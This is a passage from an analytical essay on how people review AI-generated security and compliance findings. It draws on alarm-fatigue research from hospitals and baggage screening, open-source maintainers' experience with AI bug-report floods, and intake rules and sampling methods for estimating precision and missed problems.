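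The company could still use the second verifier to decide the order of review. People would review candidates that pass both checks first, so a mistaken rejection would delay the discovery of a real violation instead of preventing it. Candidates with a failed reproducer can likewise wait in a separate queue marked "not reproduced", since a real flaw may depend on rare timing. The company can immediately discard candidates that break a firm rule, such as those that quote a clause that doesn't exist. The loss figures above are assumptions, and a company can learn its own only by having people check a sample of the candidates the verifier rejected.

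## How frequent false alarms change what reviewers do

After many alarms that needed no action, people respond more slowly, less thoroughly or not at all, a pattern known in hospitals as alarm fatigue. The cost calculations so far leave this out, because they assume a reviewer who spends half an hour on each candidate and always decides correctly.

Three separate effects can look like alarm fatigue:

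- People answer fewer alarms once they learn that most are false.
- They overlook problems that they rarely see.
- They run out of time, which can happen even if every alarm is real.

More accurate alarms give people a reason to respond, but a reviewer who already has more real findings than they have time to review needs fewer findings or more colleagues to share the work.

### Answering alarms as often as they are true

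In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with aircraft cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true, depending on the condition. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so a student who expected a quarter of the alarms to be true answered roughly a quarter of them. The other 10% followed an all-or-none strategy.

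Matching is a poor strategy for a reviewer who can't tell which alarms are true. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 equally convincing findings, of which 25 are real, and reads 25 at random. About six of the findings they read will be real. At the earlier figures of $25 per review and $5,000 per confirmed violation, skipping the other 75 saves $1,875 but misses violations worth about $94,000.

Most reviewers choose which findings to check by looking at the title, the file and the evidence. The better these are as a guide, the less reviewers lose by skipping some findings. Later laboratory experiments found that people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether an alarm was valid, even if the check took some effort, though the benefit depended on how busy they were with other tasks. This is fairly encouraging for AI findings, which nearly always come with something to check, but most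 people who review them have other work to do.

### Overlooking problems that rarely appear

A reviewer who opens every finding can still misjudge some of them, and this seems to happen more often when real problems are rare. The evidence comes mainly from studies of visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner simulated airport baggage screening in the best-known experiment, published in 2005. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets people missed was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of the images as when they appeared in half.

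*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, and the average shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations. People therefore miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. In typical experiments, the miss rate rises from about 10% to between 30% and 40%. Rarity had no reliable effect on how well people could tell a target from other objects.

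The true average shift is probably smaller than 1.8, though its direction is much less doubtful than its size. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

Experience offers little protection against the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The effect did not appear in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, where even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones, possibly because the task was easy.

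Detection gets much worse for extremely rare targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. They spotted only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection depended on how rare each kind of item was, so a reviewer who often sees real memory errors might still overlook a kind of permissions flaw that appears once a year.

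This is another reason to check candidates automatically before people see them. In the search of a million transcripts, reviewers received 10,089 candidates, of which 90 were real violations. Suppose reviewers miss 35% of the real violations when about 1% of candidates are real, and 10% when about half are. Without a verifier, they would confirm fewer than 60 of the 90. The first verifier in the previous section discards four or five real violations, but 46% of the candidates it passes are real, so reviewers would confirm about 77.

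This argument doesn't support using the second verifier, because real violations are no longer rare in the queue it checks. Their share is already close to the 50% that most experiments use as their baseline. These figures also depend on the assumption that people who spend half an hour on a transcript behave like people who look at a picture for a few seconds, and the real effect could be much smaller.

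The shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. In a search for something rare, they mostly learn that they were right to report nothing, so they seem to come to expect that there is seldom anything to find. Some experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback found the reverse. As a category became rarer, people widened it to include items they had previously left out.

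Reviewers of AI findings get little feedback about their misses. A maintainer who wrongly rejects a security report may learn of the mistake only if someone else reports the same flaw or an attacker uses it. So reviewers' tendency to reject findings may be weaker than in the laboratory. But a reviewer who hasn't seen a serious flaw for months may start to treat minor ones as serious.

### Monitor alarms in intensive care

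Hospitals have the longest record of people working with alarms that are usually false. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris et al., 2014) reports on every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or one about every eight minutes.

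Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of heart-rhythm problem, and 88.8% were false. Even brushing one's teeth can set off such an alarm. Many true alarms needed no response either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat, 93% were for episodes too short to call for treatment.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not record how nurses responded to them. They do describe a death, made public in 2010, in which a monitor repeatedly signalled a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarm. Government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

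For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Whenever a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They also counted the alarms that had needed no action from the same child in the previous two hours. The typical times below are estimates from a statistical model, while the last column comes directly from the recordings.

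| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Typical response, intensive care | Typical response, general ward | Time to answer 75% of alarms, general ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

The delay on the ward was mostly in the slowest responses. After 80 or more needless alarms, nurses answered half of the new ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than nurses who had heard fewer than 30. But the slowest quarter of their responses took nearly an hour or more. An average response time can hide these long delays, which may do the most harm.

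Alarm fatigue is only one possible explanation for the delay. A very sick child sets off more alarms and also gives the nurse more to do, so some of the delay may be due to lack of time. A nurse may also know that a particular child keeps pulling off a sensor, in which case waiting is sensible. The sample was too small to separate these possibilities, and the differences between the middle and highest groups could be due to chance. The nurses also knew they were on camera, and four of the 36 said this made them respond faster.

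A much larger study found a far smaller effect. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and half of the low-severity ones within 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour delayed the confirmation of a high-severity alarm by one second, while an extra 4.8 an hour was enough to delay a low-severity one by the same amount.

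The busier departments had about 120 alarms an hour. If the relationship held that far, doubling the load would add about a second to the response time for severe alarms and 25 seconds for the rest. Staff apparently kept up with the severe alarms and let the others wait. This doesn't contradict Bonafide and colleagues, because staff can confirm an alarm without examining the patient. It suggests that people can cope with many alarms if they trust the severity labels. A reviewer can't rely on labels in the same way when an AI rates nine findings in ten as critical or high.

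Nurses describe a heavier burden than the Swedish timings suggest. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies published between 2015 and 2025. In one, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led people to silence or ignore alarms. In another, 75% said alarms added to their physical exhaustion. The effect may reinforce itself, because nurses who are already burnt out seem more prone to alarm fatigue. The review included studies regardless of quality, and much of the evidence is self-reported. It is good evidence that alarms wear nurses out, but weaker evidence about how often patients come to harm.

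### Drug warnings that doctors override

Alerts from prescribing software are closer to AI findings because they make a specific claim in words. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn that the drug interacts with another one the patient takes. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. Doctors and other staff override up to 90% of these warnings, according to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, which lists low clinical relevance and poor visual design among the reasons.

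An override can mean several things, though people often cite such figures as proof that doctors ignore warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 warnings from a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020. Doctors overrode about 92% of them. The most common reason, at 33%, was that they would monitor the patient as the warning recommended. Another 27.1% said they would adjust the dose as recommended. So in about six overrides out of ten, the doctor claimed to be following the advice. Some may have picked whichever reason was quickest to select, but we can't tell which ones from the override rate alone.

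Doctors override far fewer warnings when the warnings are specific to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down these drugs slowly. Doctors overrode 882 (37%). The details suggest that they were using judgement:

- If the patient already had such a painkiller on record, doctors overrode 60% of the warnings. If not, they overrode 4%.
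- They overrode 30% of warnings for patients with the slowest breakdown of the drug, compared with 39% for those with a milder form.
- Emergency doctors overrode 4% and family and internal medicine doctors 52%.

The yearly override rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign that doctors grew tired of the warnings. They may still have had alarm fatigue from the hospital's other warnings, which may have been less useful. But people can evidently keep responding to some kinds of warnings for years.

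*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false warnings can lead doctors to override alerts automatically, including those that could prevent harm. People reviewing a queue of AI findings with a "reject" button may develop the same habit. If a project tracks only how many findings reviewers reject, its team won't be able to tell which rejections were considered and which were automatic.

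### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

If needless alarms cause slow responses, removing them should speed responses up. Hospitals have repeatedly managed to remove alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) reviews recent attempts, which include setting alarm limits for each patient and training nurses. In one American study, adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15% reduced needless alarms by 43% "without compromising patient safety".

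Safety is harder to establish. Serious harm from a missed alarm is rare, so a small study will usually include no cases even if the change is unsafe. If none of 500 patients were harmed after a change, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.6%. Many of the attempts in the review were local quality-improvement projects, which are rarely large enough to rule out such a rate. Ten years ago, wider limits and short delays before an alarm sounds were already promising but unproven. The new review adds more small successes but doesn't settle the question.

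Efforts to improve how nurses handle alarms don't guarantee good responses either. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compares intensive care nurses' responses before and after one such effort. The share of alarms that nurses handled effectively, by checking the cause and either acting on it or telling a doctor, rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. The other 53% got an ineffective response, such as a late one or none at all.

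The nurses may have kept some of their old habits, or they may have had no time to respond to more alarms. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations, or rule out that something else changed in the meantime.

Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*, also found in a pilot project that changing the default settings of one unit's heart monitors and giving nurses a training session was not enough to improve alarm fatigue. Setting alarms for each patient might work better, but Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, point out that nurses may not do it because they are busy and already suffer from alarm fatigue. Maintainers overloaded by a tool's alarms may likewise never find time to configure it.

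### Correct alarms that need no action

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Its alarms resemble AI findings more than a heart monitor's do, because an analyst often has to investigate an alarm to find out what it means. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in these centres and interviewed 21.

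Participants agreed that their tools raise a great many alarms that reveal no real threat, but they attributed most of these to "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects the behaviour it looks for but the behaviour is legitimate. For example, a tool might flag an administrator who logs in to 300 machines within an hour to install an update. A better detector of mass logins would still raise that alarm unless it also had information about the update.

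Interviews are a good way to learn how analysts interpret their alarms, but they don't measure how many real attacks analysts overlook or how much analysts slow down. The 99% in the title is not a measured rate.

A hospital alarm or a reported software flaw can be correct without needing action. Bonafide and colleagues recorded whether each alarm was correct and whether it needed action, and curl's maintainers did the same for the 45 findings from Anthropic's OSS-Scanner.

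| Source of alarms or findings | Correct | Needed action |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors in children's intensive care | 75.6% | 12.9% |
| Monitors on a children's ward | 38.9% | 1.0% |
| OSS-Scanner on curl | 91% | 11% as security flaws |

The comparison isn't exact, because curl's developers may still fix ordinary bugs. But whoever receives a security report must drop other work to assess it, and that effort is wasted if the report describes no security problem. If maintainers learn from experience as the nurses seem to, the 11% will affect their behaviour more than the 91%. A search could therefore cause alarm fatigue even if nearly everything it reports is true.

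### When a report is persuasive

The comparison with hospitals has limits. A monitor alarm is a sound and a number, and a nurse at the bedside can often tell within seconds whether the child is in trouble. An AI report may run to several pages, with code, a severity rating and a proposed fix. It takes much longer to refute than a monitor alarm, though it can usually wait a day.

ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* quotes Seth Larson, who triages security reports for open-source projects. Larson says bad AI reports take time to refute because they look legitimate at first, and he suggests treating them as if they were malicious. That would protect maintainers' time, but it would also make it easier for them to dismiss a real flaw because the report sounds machine-written.

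Some maintainers judge code by appearance. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests, or proposed code changes, that maintainers had labelled as low-quality AI output. The number of these requests peaked in May 2026. Maintainers usually closed them within three days, mostly without giving a reason. The reasons they did give ranged from concrete faults, such as code that failed to build, to "looks AI to me". That judgement may often be right about who wrote the code, but it doesn't establish whether the code works, and it will become less useful as good contributors use AI too.

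The opposite mistake is over-trust, which is accepting a report or code change without checking it enough. *On Autopilot?* (2026) compares AI-assisted pull requests with ones people wrote without AI. Reviewers gave significantly less feedback on the AI-assisted ones. Of these, 67.5% came from people who had not previously owned any of the code. Contributors with less ownership got faster approval and lighter reviews than core members did, though one would expect newcomers' code to get more scrutiny.

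Less feedback doesn't prove over-trust, however. The AI-assisted changes may have been simpler or cleaner. Short comments can also reflect neglect, as in Vanderose's cases, where maintainers closed requests without explanation. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to count the faults in the changes that reviewers accepted.

Research on rare targets suggests that over-trust may grow as AI searches improve. When only 1% of candidates are real, reviewers are looking for the rare real one, but 94% of the candidates that Anthropic's outside firms reviewed were real. At that rate false findings are the rare targets, and a reviewer who has just accepted 20 good findings may not look hard at the next. If 58 of 1,000 findings are false, a reviewer who overlooks 10% of the false ones would accept about six of them, and one who overlooks 35% would accept about 20. This is a prediction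 from research on baggage and medical images, and no study has yet tested it on AI findings.

Accepting a false finding can do harm, though it is sometimes harmless. A maintainer who trusted OSS-Scanner because its other reports were sound could have made curl less secure by applying the one fix that had the problem backwards. In a document search, someone who accepts a false contradiction might replace a correct figure in a contract with a wrong one.

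Better precision, then, changes which mistake reviewers are likely to make. They tend to neglect real findings when most findings are false, and they may accept false ones when most are real. In both cases they need a quick way to test a claim. A reproducer helps a sceptical maintainer take a real flaw seriously and lets a trusting one check the claim by running it. A manager could measure both kinds of mistake by planting test cases with known answers in the queue.

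### What open-source maintainers report

The most direct evidence on people who review AI output is a 2026 survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* announced the results in October. Maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI output, rising to 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. Contributions had grown for 59% of maintainers overall and 69% of those in large projects.

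Maintainers of large projects reported more trouble, even though such projects might seem better able to share out the extra work. In *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, Carter, who leads research at the Linux Foundation, reports that 64% of these maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. They ranked burnout as their main concern, ahead of code quality. Carter describes submissions that look clean at first but lack proper tests or don't fit the project's design, which matches Larson's account of security reports.

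*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) also reports that people in the survey who use AI said it cuts their reviewing time by more than 40%. This seems to conflict with the survey's other result, but both can be true, because AI may shorten one person's work on a review while the extra contributions slow the whole queue. If each review takes 40% less time but twice as many contributions arrive, the total work still rises by 20%.

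Contributors and maintainers also see the same code differently. Six in ten contributors said they read every line an AI writes and run full tests before they submit it, and very few admitted to skipping these checks altogether. But maintainers judged a quarter of what they received to be poor. The difference may arise because careful contributors are more likely to answer a survey, and because a few careless people with an AI agent can submit a lot of code.

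About a quarter of maintainers had no check in place for AI-assisted code, and others relied on knowing the contributor. Over-trust could do the most damage in these cases. Three in four maintainers used AI tools to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for logic errors. This saves time, but a maintainer who reads only the summary depends on a model that may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the code.

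All these figures are respondents' estimates and opinions. The survey didn't measure how long reviews took or whether maintainers' decisions were right, and it mostly concerned pull requests rather than reports of flaws. The results for large projects come from only some of the 234 respondents. If 60 of them maintained large projects, for example, the 64% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Red Hat, which sells open-source software, sponsored the study, though the company has no obvious way to gain from these answers.

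Lack of time is the best-supported explanation for maintainers' difficulties. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) cites estimates from Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation. A popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects now get hundreds at once. Robinson estimates that each report takes two to eight hours of unplanned work. At that rate, 200 reports would take one full-time reviewer 10 to 40 weeks, so a real flaw could sit unread for months even if reviewers weren't tired of false alarms.

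GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) says that most contributors act in good faith, but even well-meant submissions can overwhelm maintainers when they arrive faster than people can review them. Limiting how many findings a tool may submit addresses this problem directly, while making the tool more accurate helps only if it also sends fewer reports.

Much less is known about the other two effects among people who review AI findings. The Linux Foundation asked maintainers for their impressions, *On Autopilot?* measured feedback and approval, and Vanderose studied requests maintainers had already labelled as bad. None of these studies varied the share of real findings in reviewers' queues and then counted how many real findings the reviewers rejected and how many false ones they accepted. The Wikipedia experiment with CLAIRE comes closest, since editors found more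 inconsistencies with the agent even though about half of its flags were wrong. But it tested one tool in a short trial, so it can't show how many false alarms the editors would have tolerated, or for how long.

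## Deciding what reviewers see and measuring what is missed

An AI search can produce more findings than reviewers have time to read, and long exposure to false alarms can make their responses worse. Someone therefore has to decide which findings to show them and in what order. This selection leaves out some real problems, so someone also has to estimate how many.

### When a finding is worth showing

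Let p be the probability that a finding is real, B the benefit of acting on it if it is, and r the cost of reviewing it. Showing the finding pays when

p × B > r.

If a review costs $25 and a confirmed violation is worth $5,000, a finding is worth showing to a reviewer when its chance of being real is above 0.5%. This calculation leaves out the computing cost included in the earlier formula for extending a search, because the company has already spent that money. A spelling mistake worth $10 doesn't justify a $25 review, even if the AI is certain to be right.

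B can be much lower than a problem's severity suggests, because it counts only what changes when someone acts. B is zero if the team already knows about the flaw, and close to zero if nobody runs the code. *Security bugs*, the Linux kernel's instructions for reporting flaws, gives the example of a file that one person maintains and nobody has changed for over a year. Such a file probably has almost no users left, so an unimportant report about it isn't worth the maintainer's time.

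The rule also needs a correction if reviewers sometimes accept false findings. Suppose they accept 10% of them, and each one does $2,000 of damage, for example by putting a wrong figure into a contract. Showing a false finding then costs an average of $200 on top of the cost of the review, and the required probability rises from 0.5% to 4.3%.

### Ranking findings when time is short

The display rule assumes that the company can pay for every review that is worth its cost. If reviewers' hours are fixed, they should start with the findings with the highest expected benefit per hour, which is p × B divided by the time a review takes.

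| | Possible takeover of a server | Misleading error message |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being real | 5% | 90% |
| Benefit if real | $100,000 | $200 |
| Review time | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Expected benefit | $5,000 | $180 |
| Expected benefit per hour | $2,500 | $360 |

Both findings pass the display rule at $50 an hour, but the unlikely takeover ranks first because its expected benefit per hour of review is about seven times as large. Suppose a reviewer has 20 hours this week and a queue of ten possible takeovers and 40 error messages. Reviewing the possible takeovers has an expected benefit of $50,000. Reviewing the error messages instead would confirm 36, worth $7,200.

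The better choice will look worse in most weeks, because there is a 60% chance that none of the ten suspected takeovers is real and the reviewer will have spent 20 hours on false alarms. A manager who judges the search by its precision would prefer the week with 36 confirmed findings.

Inflated severity ratings lead to the same mistake. If the AI rates the error messages as grave too, each appears to be worth 90% × $100,000 for half an hour's work, or $180,000 an hour. All 40 then move ahead of the takeovers, and checking them takes up the week. When grave and trivial problems get the same rating, the ranking depends only on how likely each finding is to be real and how quickly it can be confirmed, and small, obvious faults usually score better on both.

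A team can partly correct for this by replacing each rating with the average value of past findings that had it. If one in ten findings rated critical was worth $100,000 and the rest were worth $200 each, a critical rating would be worth about $10,000. This stops critical findings from crowding out everything else, but it can't separate the one grave finding from the nine trivial ones. To tell them apart, reviewers need facts such as whether an attacker can reach the code.

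### Queues designed never to miss a flaw

Many security teams built their queues on a different principle, that reviewers should never dismiss a real vulnerability. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, describes triage queues of this kind at Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company that Ellis helped to build. Ellis still thinks the principle is right. A false alarm wastes an hour, while a wrong dismissal loses the flaw, and the next person to find it may not report it. The dismissal may also persuade the researcher that reporting isn't worth the effort.

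In the display rule, this principle makes B so large that every plausible report gets a review. That was practical when convincing false reports were rare. Obvious junk still takes little time to close, but AI has made it easy to send large numbers of reports that each take a skilled person an hour to rule out.

Ellis cites figures from Joe Miller's talk about Microsoft's queue. Submissions had grown tenfold to around 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has since fallen to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem doesn't exist. At an hour each, the current 24% takes about 2,400 hours a month, or full-time work for about 15 engineers. When Microsoft received 1,000 reports a month, even the peak rate of 42% would have taken only 420 hours.

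Even if a team never dismisses a report too quickly, it can still miss real flaws because it may never reach some of the reports. Ranking the reports at least lets the team choose which ones to leave until last.

### What intake rules cost in missed problems

Overloaded projects have tried to limit the reports they receive. Ellis calls limits on AI-assisted reports, on researchers with little reputation and on the number of open reports a "Band-Aid". They can relieve the load for a while, but a real flaw is a risk whoever finds it, and refusing the report doesn't remove the risk. Ellis would rather give researchers better tools and training. The objection to limits is stronger for some rules than others, because some shut out far more good reports.

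Merging duplicate reports hides very few real flaws. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, complained in May 2026 that AI reports had made the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable", with enormous duplication, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. If ten people report one flaw, merging their reports saves nine reviews. But two different flaws in the same function can look like one, and developers may then fix the first and close both reports. Rerunning every merged report's reproducer after the fix would catch most of these mistakes.

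The number of duplicate reports also helps with ranking, because attackers can probably find a bug that ten people found independently in a week. Under the Linux kernel instructions, reporters should treat any bug they found with AI as already public, since several researchers often find the same one on the same day. Reporters should still withhold the reproducer, which would give attackers a working method.

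Separate queues for urgent and routine problems also lose little if someone reads both. The kernel's private security list is for bugs that are easy to exploit, threaten many users and give an attacker abilities they shouldn't have on a correctly configured system. Most of the bugs people sent there were ordinary. Reporters who are unsure should still use the private list, because the security team would rather check a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability. Ellis defends the same principle for a larger class of problems. But a grave flaw filed as routine may wait a long time, and reviewers will miss it if they never reach the routine queue. A team can reserve a few hours a week for that queue.

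Caps on reports can keep reviewers from seeing serious flaws. In June 2026, Apple introduced a cap on open security bug reports and a 30-day cool-off period (9to5Mac, *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*). The startup Bynario then used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. One could have given an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, but Bynario couldn't report it because it had reached its limit after five reports that year (MacRumors, *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop*, 2026). Bynario's chief executive estimated that the flaw was worth $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market (The Decoder, *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*).

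Apple lets researchers ask for a higher quota, and it later contacted Bynario and began reviewing Bynario's findings, so the cap only delayed the report. A less scrupulous finder might have sold the flaw. Letting researchers swap a waiting report for a more serious one would keep the limit and avoid this failure.

Some projects have stopped taking reports. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in the programme after invalid AI-written ones overwhelmed its reviewers. The curl project, which had already ended its bounty, closed its submission form from 1 July to 3 August, as it had announced in June (curl, 2026).

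Within days of the pause starting, the maintainers felt relief and returned to neglected features and documentation, according to curl's *What the bliss taught us* (2026). No emergency came up, and no company bought a support contract to keep access to the team. But the post appeared on the day reports resumed, too early to know whether attackers had benefited. In the spring, curl had received about one report a day and confirmed 15–16% of them. At that rate, the pause would have delayed reports of about five security flaws by up to a month.

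### Requiring evidence, money or a reputation

Other rules make each report harder to send. In May 2026, GitHub began requiring a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve. Researchers may use any AI tool, but they must check its output first and keep the report to a short summary, steps to reproduce the problem and a statement of its impact. Reporting a problem on GitHub's published list of ineligible problems can damage the sender's reputation on HackerOne. Researchers now receive GitHub merchandise instead of money for findings that lead to a fix but pose no significant risk.

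Apple also requires a reliable way to reproduce the problem. It pays for the first complete report even if someone else sent an incomplete one earlier, which removes a reason to rush out unfinished reports.

Requiring a reproducer removes many false alarms, but it also excludes real flaws that are hard to trigger. Microsoft's MDASH failed to trigger about 12% of the known flaws in a benchmark, so a strict rule would have excluded those flaws from its reports. Under the Linux kernel instructions, a bug nobody can reproduce is not exploitable and so is not a security bug. That goes too far for flaws that depend on rare timing, because an attacker can try thousands of times. The instructions' later section on AI-assisted reports is more careful, saying only that people should seriously question a report without a working reproducer.

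The kernel developers also want a tested fix, partly because many AI tools are better at writing code than at judging it. Even a wrong fix can help a maintainer understand the bug. This requirement used to exclude people who could find a flaw but not repair it. It excludes fewer now that AI can draft the repair, but a maintainer still has to check that the repair is safe.

A charge would discourage people from sending reports they don't believe in. Cohen's *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* proposes a deposit of perhaps $100. If senders lose the deposit whenever a report is false, submitting one for a $2,000 bounty is worthwhile only if it has at least a 4.8% chance of being real. For a $250 bounty, the chance must be at least 29%. Without a deposit, any chance above zero is enough if the report costs nothing to write.

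Cohen would refund anyone who made an earnest mistake. That protects honest reporters, but someone has to decide who was earnest, and Cohen accepts that a plain fee may be necessary if those decisions cause too many arguments. A fee would shut out some of the best reports. Someone who notices a flaw by accident and wants no reward has little reason to pay to report it, and $100 is a lot of money for many students.

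Reputation rules cost less but are harder on newcomers. In July, GitHub (2026) created an invitation-only tier that pays at least $30,000 for a critical flaw and $1,000 for a low-severity one, compared with $10,000 and $250 in the public programme. Researchers can qualify for the higher tier with one critical finding or seven low-severity ones. In the public programme, researchers without a good enough record on HackerOne can submit up to four reports to build one.

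Four chances are probably enough for a newcomer with one excellent finding, but 1,000 newcomers could still send 4,000 reports. Reputation also depends on reviewers' verdicts, which can be wrong, so a newcomer could lose a chance through no fault of their own. *On AI Slop vs OSS Security*, which devansh writes as a HackerOne team lead with a decade of experience, describes cases where it was "almost impossible" to tell an invented flaw from a real one.

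The rules based on evidence are easier to defend than the others because they depend on the report, not on who sent it or how many others came before it. A project could combine the two kinds by keeping any caps, fees or reputation thresholds but exempting reports whose reproducer works on the project's own test machine. Bynario could then have reported its flaw if it had a working reproducer.

### Running the search in-house

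Projects can also search their own code and rely less on outsiders. Valsorda argues that maintainers used to owe security reporters a prompt answer because reporters gave them scarce knowledge and kept it secret until a fix was ready. Now maintainers and attackers can run the same models and find much the same flaws. A security inbox contains about the same share of real findings as a model's output, so Valsorda sees little value in reports from strangers who can't help with triage. Maintainers still have to judge findings, fix them quickly and prevent new ones, which probably means running AI analysis among the automatic checks on each code change.

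Maintainers who run the search themselves can give the model their list of known issues, set the threshold to suit their own needs, and pause the search until they have dealt with existing findings. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) is a step in this direction. The Firefox bounty now encourages original research over results that Mozilla's internal processes already produce.

The argument is weaker where different searches find different flaws. AISLE found six flaws in curl after two other tools had found nothing, and an outside researcher then found a much more serious one. A project that relied only on its own tool would probably have missed these flaws for longer.

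Many open-source projects also can't pay people to judge the results. According to an article for the Association for Computing Machinery, covered in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), many projects lack reliable revenue. The Apache Software Foundation took in about $2.4 million in 2024, less than 1% of the Linux Foundation's $292 million.

Valsorda's case, which makes an exception for outsiders the maintainers already trust, is therefore stronger against unchecked reports from strangers than against outside help in general. Valsorda first thought curl's pause went too far, but then could find no argument that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

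### Estimating precision and misses from samples

Whatever rule a team adopts, it needs two random samples to measure how well the rule works. One, drawn from the findings that reviewers see, measures precision. If people check 200 of these findings at random and 150 are real, precision is about 75%, plus or minus six percentage points.

The other sample comes from the candidates that the system discarded, and it matters more as software makes more of the decisions. HackenProof, a bug bounty platform, now triages 70% of its submissions without human involvement and aims for 85% by the end of 2026, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). If the software wrongly rejects a report, the platform may never find out unless someone checks the rejected reports.

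Suppose a system discards 30,000 candidates, and people carefully check 300 of them chosen at random and find no real problem. If a share x of the discarded candidates were real problems, the chance of finding none would be about (1 − x)^300. This falls to 5% when x is about 1%, so the team can be 95% confident that the share is below 1%. When a check finds no problems, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

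One percent of 30,000 is still 300 problems. If the system had passed on 90 real problems, its checks might have kept as little as 23% of the real problems (90 of 390). The sample is consistent with both this and a system that discarded nothing real. If the sample had contained one real problem, the best estimate for the whole pile would be 100, and the upper limit would be nearly 500.

Establishing a much tighter limit would take far more time. To be 95% confident that fewer than ten real problems remain among the 30,000, the team would have to check about 7,800 items and find no real problems. At half an hour each, that would take 3,900 hours, compared with 150 hours for the sample of 300.

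When a team checks discarded candidates, it can sample more heavily from those that came closest to passing, because they are the most likely to be real. It must also sample some of the rest, or it will never notice a kind of problem that the system always scores near zero. It must then estimate the number of missed problems in each group separately.

Reviewing only the top-ranked findings biases the precision estimate in a similar way. Suppose a search produces 1,000 findings, and reviewers read the top 100 and find that 90 are real. If only 20% of the other 900 are real, the precision of the whole list is 27%, not 90%. The team can discover this by also reviewing 50 findings chosen at random from the other 900. If ten of the 50 are real, the team can estimate that about 180 of the 900 are real, give or take 100. Adding the 90 from the top gives an estimated precision of 27% for the whole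 list. Simply averaging all 150 verdicts would give 67%, because top-ranked findings are overrepresented in the sample.

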